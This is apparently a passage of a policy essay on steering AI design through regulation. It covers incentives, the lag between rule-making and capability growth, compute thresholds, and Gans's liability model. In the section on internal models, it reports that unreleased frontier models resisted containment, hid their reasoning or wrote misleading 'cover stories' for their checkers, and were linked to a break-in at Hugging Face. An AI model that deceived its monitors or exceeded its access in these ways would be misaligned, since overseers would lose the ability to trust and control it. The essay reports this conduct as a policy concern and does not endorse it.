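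That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A company can claim a credit for useful work it would have done anyway, without any elaborate scheme. The orphan drug credit had a simpler test because officials can estimate how many people have a disease, but safety research has no similar number. The government could still pay for some work that a company would otherwise skip, but much of the money might go to ordinary product development.

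The customer credit is more promising as a way to influence design. Arbel suggests certifying systems partly on whether people can interpret their core reasoning, which would directly favor one of the disputed designs. Suppose a certified system costs $100 and a rival with hidden reasoning costs $92. A 10% credit reduces the certified system's price to $90, so the safer system becomes cheaper. If the rival costs $70, the credit isn't enough. As in Galasso and Luo's model, the incentive works only when the payoff gap is small.

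Arbel is too confident about prestige, arguing that a company can't consistently fake the achievements needed to top a leaderboard. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test because their software detected it. A safety leaderboard would need tests that developers can't prepare for, and someone would have to check that high-scoring models also behaved well in ordinary use. Arbel also cites a federal workplace-safety program whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But safer companies may be more likely to join, so the program may not have caused the whole difference.

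### Comparisons with reactors and airliners

People who want stronger AI regulation often point to nuclear power and aviation. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, and its leaders suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison has some merit because only a few companies can train the most capable models, training them requires large data centers, and an accident could harm people who never chose to use the product.

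AI regulators have no agreed measure, comparable to a radiation dose or an engine shutdown rate, for deciding when a developer has earned permission to release a more autonomous agent.

Incident reports might eventually let regulators compare the safety of different designs, but the current definitions are too narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in the California and New York laws involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. Only the fourth, deception by a model, can cover a near miss. If AI developers had to report a wider range of failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, regulators could compare designs before anyone died, as the FAA did with engine shutdowns.

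Arbel uses the nuclear industry to make a different point, that a safety culture can come before regulation. After Three Mile Island, utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards throughout the industry, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers may have the same interest in raising standards, but they compete directly, so a company that discovers a cheaper way to make agents safe has a reason to keep it secret.

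The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA didn't always tell the agency about problems, and AI audits could have a similar weakness. Illinois requires AI auditors to be independent and to have access to the materials they need, according to DLA Piper (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its own framework. A company could therefore pass its audit even if its framework allowed a dangerous design.

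Airliners and reactors are also easier to keep out of a country than software. A foreign airline needs permission to land in the United States, and nobody can import a reactor unnoticed. An American licensing agency could stop a domestic company from releasing a model, but it would have much less control over weights that users can download from abroad.

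## Frontier AI: rule-making time against capability growth

In 2011 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, identified two causes of the widening gap between technology and law, known as the pacing problem. Many laws are written as if the technology they govern will stay roughly the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that AI models may have abilities that even their developers don't know about at first.

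The delay matters for steering because a company can only design to a standard that exists while the company is still choosing the design. Boeing knew what the FAA wanted while it was developing the 777. An AI developer may have replaced a model several times before a rule about that model takes effect.

### How long the rules took

| Rule | Starting point | Took effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
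| NRC emergency zones | NRC approved the rulemaking, August 2015 | December 2023 | 8 years 4 months |
| NRC Part 53 | Congress ordered it, January 2019 | April 2026 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposed it, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Commission proposed it, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

The law in the last row mostly postpones duties in the row above it. Cooley notes that the AI Act's duties have been starting in stages since it entered into force, so the process was not complete at that point.

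AI has changed a great deal in less time than most of this rule-making took. When the research institute Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

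The comparison is a little unfair to regulators. Public comment takes some of the time but catches mistakes, and few companies were waiting to build the reactors that the NRC's rules cover. A slow process can also take in new developments. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. European governments and the Parliament added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a law passed within a year of the draft would have lacked them.

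Governments can act much faster when they only want to stop something. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 worked almost at once. But such an order restricts a finished product and doesn't give engineers a standard to aim at. The FAA found a quicker way to set a standard when it launched the ETOPS program for twin-engine airliners under a power it already had, 22 years before it wrote formal regulations.

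### Growth during a rulemaking

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months. While officials work on the rule, the measure grows by a factor of:

    growth = 2^(L ÷ d)

The most widely cited measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt many of the tasks, then fits a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the human expert's time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

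*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes press coverage of the results. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table uses that doubling time and two longer ones.

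| Time to make the rule | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 4.7 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |
| 84 months | 4,096 times | 2.1 million times | 10.6 million times |

The last row is too extreme to take literally. If models could do one-hour tasks when officials began a rule that took seven years to make, 2.1-million-fold growth would mean that by the end they could do tasks that take a person about a thousand working years. No test exists for tasks that long, and the trend could easily break before then.

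Even the middle row depends heavily on which years go into the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, those rates give growth of about 48, 330 and 5,300 times. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half, and that rounding alone accounts for the difference between 35-fold and 48-fold growth.

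By the same formula, a regulator facing a doubling time of 3.6 months would have to finish a rule within about 12 months to keep growth over that period below tenfold. Winter and Bullock use solar power as an example of institutions misjudging exponential growth. The International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar would level off while it grew about 25% a year. This was a much easier problem because solar doubled only about every 37 months, so a rule that took three years to write would have applied to an industry about twice its original size.

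The doubling time may keep falling because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the doubling time halves, growth during a rulemaking is squared, so 35-fold growth becomes more than 1,200-fold.

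### Why task length is not a measure of danger

A model that can do longer programming tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. The harm it could do depends on the tasks, who has access, which safeguards work and how well potential victims can protect themselves. A model might become far better at routine software work without adding much risk, or a small improvement might take it past an important threshold in biology. Engine shutdown rates were a much more useful measure of risk for the FAA because a shutdown is part of the accident the agency wanted to prevent.

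The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model that can complete tasks 1,024 times as long is not necessarily 1,024 times as capable.

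In January METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The November update also relies mostly on estimated times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time matters more to a regulator, because at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size in the horizons changes the date when models reach a given level by only about four months.

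A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. If performance improved as fast on real work as on the tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the length of task that models can handle must be doubling more slowly in real work than on the tests.

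METR's own newer tests partly support this. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, and none of the designs was good enough. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close, while a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short.

These objections make the growth figures a poor forecast of harm, but it is hard to dispute that capabilities are growing. A rule based on what models could do when officials started work will describe systems that developers have already replaced. METR added results for five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, which is about as long as it took to make the Digital Omnibus, the fastest law in the first table.

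### Compute thresholds

Legislators can't measure a model's danger directly, so they often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, as a proxy. California's main threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and it is harder to manipulate than a test score.

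The thresholds become less useful as training gets more efficient. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need only about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds. The newest models from the largest companies very likely still exceed them, but smaller models that can do what the largest could do a few years earlier can fall below them.

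California's law counts later rounds of training toward its threshold but not the computation a model uses to answer questions, which can also improve its performance. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on hard problems when it spent longer reasoning about them. A developer could train a model on 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and let customers pay for ten times as much reasoning, and the law would treat it the same as a model that answered immediately.

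This gives companies a small reason to move computation from training to use, though nobody appears to have shown that any company has done so to avoid a rule. Better performance is enough to explain the shift, which wouldn't clearly make AI safer.

The 60-minute rule for airliners became outdated in much the same way, but the FAA could replace its engine count with a measured failure rate. AI regulators don't have an equivalent measure yet. In the meantime, the European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

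### Models that stay inside the company

Regulators mostly see AI models when companies release them, but the strongest models might not be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes models far more powerful than those on sale. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

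Most of the sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed in its quoted reply that it has stronger unreleased models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even at a cost. Unreleased models have also done visible damage, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

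Because of internal models, rules lag further behind AI capability than the date of a law suggests. METR's published time horizons cover only public models. If the best internal model is six months ahead and time horizons double every 3.6 months, officials who rely on public results start with a figure about a third of the true one.

Slow rule-making may also favor the wrong design. Readable reasoning is a possible example, because Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. If that becomes common, a law that rewards readable reasoning could arrive after the design has lost much of its safety advantage.

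Rules that apply at release can also encourage a company to keep a risky model for internal use, where it could still help design the next one. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. California's rules cover more, requiring large developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the state relies on the developers to make those assessments.

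### Postponed and disputed duties

The EU's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, reports that stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into other products until August 2, 2028. The deadline for stand-alone systems is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

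FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the delay was meant to give officials time to finish the technical standards and set up national authorities. That is reasonable, since companies can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out. The delay didn't affect the duties most relevant to frontier AI. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the provisions on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the same law gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

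In the United States, the dispute is about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws remain in force for now. Congress has not passed the House or Senate drafts on frontier AI, and their supporters will have to start again when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

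Uncertainty of this kind weakens the incentive to choose a safer design. In the example based on Galasso and Luo's model, a cost of 1 per injury made the safer technology worthwhile and the slightly more profitable risky one not. Suppose the company thinks there is only a probability p that it will ever face that cost:

    effort on the safer technology  = −0.05 + 0.15p
    effort on the riskier one       =  0.10 − 0.20p

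The company drops the riskier technology only if p is at least one half, and works on the safer one only if p is above one third. If a duty seems more likely than not to disappear, the company may therefore keep the riskier project, even if the duty later takes effect on time. CFC manufacturers behaved similarly when they dropped their research on substitutes and later resumed it.

The length of a delay matters more for AI than for slower technologies. A nuclear plant can run for 60 years, so postponing a duty by 16 months hardly affects its owner's choice of design. An AI product may be on sale for less than 16 months, in which case the duty never applies to it.

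### Proposals for faster oversight

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society has more time than capability charts suggest. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's harms, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

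This argument is persuasive for harms that come from ordinary adoption. A hospital can't reorganize around AI every 3.6 months, so its regulator has time to learn from early problems. But a criminal can use a model to break into that hospital's computers without waiting for any institution to change, and a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Resilience would help against the criminal, but it is a defensive measure in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense and gives a developer little reason to choose a safer design.

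Another proposal is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, suggesting that a company's spending on AI research could determine whether the rules apply. This avoids much of the problem with compute thresholds, because a company stays covered however it divides computation between training and use, and the rules can naturally extend to models used only inside the company. California already uses a revenue threshold for its main duties, but a company that keeps its best models in-house and sells little could stay below it, so spending is a better test in that case. Neither test would reach a small company with a dangerous specialized model or a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights, and someone would still have to decide what to require of covered companies.

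Governments could also examine AI companies continuously, as they do banks. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant who don't wait for the owner to report a problem. Examiners inside an AI company could see an unreleased model months before the public and compare the company's safety claims with its internal tests. This would reduce officials' dependence on public information more than any other proposal here, and would also reduce the problem in Figueroa and colleagues' model, where a firm gains nothing by investigating its own product. But examiners need to understand the models, stay independent of the company and have the power to act on what they find.

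Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate before deciding what to require. Under this approach, which they call "radical optionality", governments would spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers while avoiding heavy rules for now. They argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late. They distrust detailed rules written in advance. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The NRC's light-water rules support their point that early rules are hard to change.

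In the growth formula, Winter and Bullock's plan reduces L. If preparation cut a three-year rulemaking to one year, growth in the meantime would fall from 1,024 times to about 10 times at the latest doubling rate. The plan's weakness is that developers would face few new requirements until officials decided the danger was clear. By then companies and their customers might depend on a riskier design, making a change more expensive. Winter and Bullock also don't want to commit to a particular response, so a developer choosing between designs today would have to guess which one a future regulator would prefer.

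Developers have suggested slowing down, which would increase the doubling time, d. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's chief executive has written about controlling the pace. Raising d from 3.6 to 7.2 months would reduce growth over three years from 1,024 times to 32, so a slowdown could help even a slow regulator. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profits first. A binding limit would reduce the competitive pressure, but governments would need time to agree on one and a way to check what companies do with models they never release.

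## Whether technology could have gone another way, and when to intervene

The proposals for faster oversight all assume that rules can change what people eventually build. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny this in *The future of AI is already written*. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less fixed the future, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

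The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. People may find it easier to take those jobs if they believe full automation is coming anyway. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though the argument could still be right.

### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also converged. When the Spanish reached Mexico, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that somebody finds it soon after it becomes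 possible. Kelly (2010) had similarly argued that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

Counts of major inventions support part of this. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person or team had described or seriously attempted 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close.

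Most ideas are less important than these, and their discovery seems to depend more on who happens to be working on them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that about 2–3% of scientific papers report a discovery that another team also makes independently. If someone else had a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody published it within 20 years would be 54–67%. For an important idea with a 10% annual chance, it would be 12%. When the First World War cut off scientists on opposing sides from each other, their research topics grew further apart each year. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is fairly robust, but the specific directions in which it develops are not.

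A safety regulator is usually concerned with which design of a technology is adopted. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval built different types of steam turbine in the 1880s, but Potter counts them as a single multiple invention. Nuclear power may have been inevitable, but its use in submarines helped determine which reactor design became dominant, and some designs are much safer than others.

Simultaneous inventors also tend to face similar prices, customers and laws, so their success is weak evidence of what happens when a rule makes one design unprofitable. Barnett and colleagues themselves list economic incentives among the forces that determine technology, and regulation changes those incentives, as it did for CFC manufacturers.

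### Order, timing and substitutes

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) replies to the essay point by point. Drago too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to represent individual people and help them keep earning a living.

Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that llamas can pull carts and that people can push wheelbarrows. The wheelbarrow is the stronger objection, because llamas lived in the Andes, far from Mexico.

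Drago's argument about energy is better. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries restrained nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for nearly the same price. Drago replies that people can create substitutes deliberately. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but subsidies and investment kept it going until it could. So whether a dangerous technology has a substitute depends partly on which alternatives governments funded earlier.

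Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology may be possible. This concession matters more than they suggest, because Bostrom's strategy only requires protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller, who mostly agrees that technology shapes society, compares technological change with the end of the British Empire. Independence was coming to Canada, Australia and India sooner or later, but Canada and Australia gained it gradually, while in India it displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. But if automation would bring new cures, as Barnett and colleagues expect, delaying it means some people will die waiting for them.

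Drago's most serious complaint is that nobody could prove the determinists wrong. If a technology appears, they can call it inevitable, and if it doesn't, they can say its advantages weren't decisive. They could avoid this by estimating the advantages in advance, and they do predict that AI systems that replace workers will beat systems that assist them, because an assistant still needs a person, while a company can build a thousand cleaning robots for a thousand rooms.

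Drago thinks assistants could stay competitive for a long time, partly because the agents of 2025 worked badly. That reason is weaker now that AI models can finish week-long tasks. His other argument, that workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, is still plausible. But workers can pay only if they have an income, and Drago himself worries that the market will shrink if automation comes first.

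### Cloning, encryption and nuclear weapons

Human cloning is the best example for people who believe restraint can work. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample, but say that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a large competitive advantage. Researchers did pursue a more immediately useful form of human cloning, and in 2013 an American team cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Cloning shows that people can leave a feasible technology unused for a generation, but not that bans were the reason, because few people wanted cloned babies anyway. The same doubt applies to mirror bacteria, where the payoff gap was also small.

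Encryption supports the determinists better. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to read coded messages. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. One country can't contain a product that anyone can copy and foreign programmers can write themselves.

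The government's export controls failed to stop strong encryption, but they led American firms to make deliberately weakened versions of their products for foreign customers. In 2015, about fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption. Attackers could use this to spy on supposedly secure connections.

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else has comparable power. They are right that no agreement prevented the invention of these weapons. The United States built the first bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. But nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

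Governments have limited which countries own nuclear weapons, even though the weapons give an overwhelming military advantage. Treaties were only part of the reason, because the bomb's ingredients are hard to make and many countries relied on American protection. This example is little evidence that governments could have prevented the bomb's invention or moved inventors to a safer substitute.

The data centers used to train frontier AI are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant, but published model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. Controls on training are therefore more likely to work than controls that start after publication.

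### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with timing any intervention. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, control is slow and expensive because companies have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and many people have a stake in keeping the technology.

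Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this means keeping several technologies available and favoring small units, short construction times and low fixed costs. Society loses some economies of scale as a result.

Suppose one large plant costs $1 billion, while ten small ones with the same total output cost $120 million each, or $1.2 billion. If the design has a serious flaw that appears as soon as the first plant runs, the owner of the large plant loses $1 billion, while the owner of the small ones loses $120 million and can cancel the other nine. The small plants cost less on average if the chance of such a flaw is above about 18.5%.

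Genus and Stirling also point out gaps in Collingridge's work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to help control it, but he didn't explain how to decide who they are or how to give them real influence over powerful companies.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulators can often understand the harm from a new technology before they understand the technology itself. If an unfamiliar factory process releases a known pollutant, for example, they know what to measure. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation know less about how a rare disaster might start, but they have strong control over a limited number of facilities and can require backup systems. Research is also fairly easy to control early, because much of it depends on public money.

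According to the article, more trouble is likely when the way a technology causes harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is hard to define. The article classes AI as hard to define. That seems right for AI as a whole, but some of its dangers, such as cyberattacks and toxins, are more familiar, and a government can understand what they do without a complete theory of AI.

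Late intervention can work too. Governments managed to phase out CFCs decades after they went on sale, largely because companies could develop other chemicals for the same uses.

### Gans's model of two paths

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models what happens when people can learn about harm only by using a technology. Two technologies, A and B, compete over two periods. Researchers choose which one to improve, and industries choose which one to use. Each technology has the same initial probability, μ, of being harmful. The larger the share of the economy that uses it, I, the more likely any harm is to show up. If none does, the probability falls to:

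    new probability = μ(1 − I) ÷ [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose μ is 0.4. If half the economy uses A without any sign of harm, the probability that A is harmful falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the whole economy uses A and nothing goes wrong, it falls to zero. The probability that B is harmful stays at 0.4, because nobody has used it. This gives the leading technology another advantage, since its rival can look more dangerous just from being untried.

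Now suppose A does turn out to be harmful. Each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and the harm costs 15. A has had one success, so it is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and industries should stop using it. Nobody has got B to work yet. Researchers can then aim for one of two results:

    improve A a second time:   20 − 15 = 5
    get B to work:             10 − (0.4 × 15) = 4

Improving A is more promising, because a second success would make it worth using despite the harm, while B starts one step behind and might be harmful too. Gans therefore finds that society should "double down" by putting more than half its researchers on A, the technology it knows to be harmful. Some should still work on B, because each additional researcher on the same technology contributes less than the last.

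The result depends on how bad the harm is, as the next table shows.

| Cost of the harm | Value of improved A | Expected value of a working B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 22 | Not worth using | 1.2 |

B is the better choice when the harm exceeds about 16.7. It is also better at a harm of 15 if its own chance of being harmful is only 0.2, because it is then worth 7. Gans finds that if both technologies are already in use and only one proves harmful, most researchers should work on the other.

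In Gans's model, the market puts too many researchers on the leading technology even when neither technology is harmful, so he isn't defending the choices companies make on their own. The model also leaves out safety research, because improvements make A more useful but never less harmful. In reality, engineers can reduce the harm from an established technology, as they did with the catalytic converter, and that is another reason to keep working on it.

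### Why liability often beats a ban

Gans compares four policies that the government can adopt once it knows A is harmful. A ban on research does worst, because a ban on using A discourages research just as much and also removes the harmful product. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because industries can still choose A if researchers improve it enough. Liability does at least as well as the tax.

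Liability's advantage comes from its effect on B. Gans assumes that a government can tax only proven harm, so B's users pay no tax. Under liability, they know they may have to pay later. Suppose both research efforts succeed, so that A is worth 20 with a known harm of 15, and B is worth 10 with a 0.4 chance of the same harm. Each industry has a position i between 0 and 1. It gets (1 − i) times A's value if it uses A, or i times B's value if it uses B. The table applies Gans's formulas to these numbers.

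| Policy | Value of A to users | Value of B to users | Share using A | Total value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 67% | 3.33 |
| Ban on using A | Banned | 10 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Tax on A | 5 | 10 | 33% | 3.17 |
| Liability up to the product's value | 5 | 6 | 45% | 3.34 |
| Unlimited liability | 5 | 4 | 56% | 3.39 |

The tax pushes too many industries toward B. Liability corrects this, but only partly if B's users can't pay more than the 10 they gain. The differences are small, and having no policy even beats the tax, but only because both research efforts succeeded. If both had failed, industries with no policy would have kept using A, at a total loss of 2.5, while the other policies would have given them no reason to use it.

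A government could do as well as unlimited liability by taxing B for its expected harm of 6. Gans's case for liability rests partly on his view that such a tax would be politically difficult, since nobody has yet seen B hurt anyone.

### When harm cannot be paid for or undone

Most of Gans's argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the harm is never more than twice the value of one research success, so a second success is always enough to outweigh it. The second is that whoever causes the harm can pay for much of it. The third is that industries and researchers can switch technologies freely, which rules out the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

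Whether a risky technology is worth trying can depend on whether people can stop using it if it proves harmful. Suppose a technology is worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 0.4 chance of causing 30 in harm each period. Its expected value in the first period is 10 − 12 = −2. If the whole economy uses it in that period, everyone then knows whether it is harmful. If people can abandon a harmful technology, the expected value of the second period is 0.6 × 10 = 6, for a total of 4. If they can't, the second period is also worth −2, for a total of −4.

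The limit on what anyone can pay for harm matters most when the harm is very large. If a product is worth 10 and has a 5% chance of causing harm that costs 1,000, its expected value to society is 10 − 50 = −40. But users who can lose at most the 10 they gain still expect to come out 9.5 ahead, so a ban would be much better. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition grows stronger when the harm is very large.

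A government could require companies to buy insurance or deposit money before they start. This would help with large but finite harms, provided somebody can estimate them, but not with a disaster that destroys the insurer and the courts. For harms like that, the main option left is to require prior approval, which regulators have to grant or refuse while they still know very little.

In Gans's model, a small trial provides little information. If a tenth of the economy uses a technology without any sign of harm, the probability that it is harmful falls only from 0.4 to 0.375. A well-monitored trial might teach more, but even one use could be too many if the harm spreads by itself. In a version of the model where research can reveal harm before anyone uses the technology, it makes sense to do the research first. Developers can test an AI model before releasing it, but unreleased models have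 already caused damage outside the companies that made them.

The possibility of very large harm also restores much of the case for diversification. A regulator may not know which technology is safer, but it can pay researchers to keep developing a second one. If the harm in the example with A and B is 22, improving A is useless and B has an expected value of 1.2. But industries can switch to B only if somebody has already got it to work.
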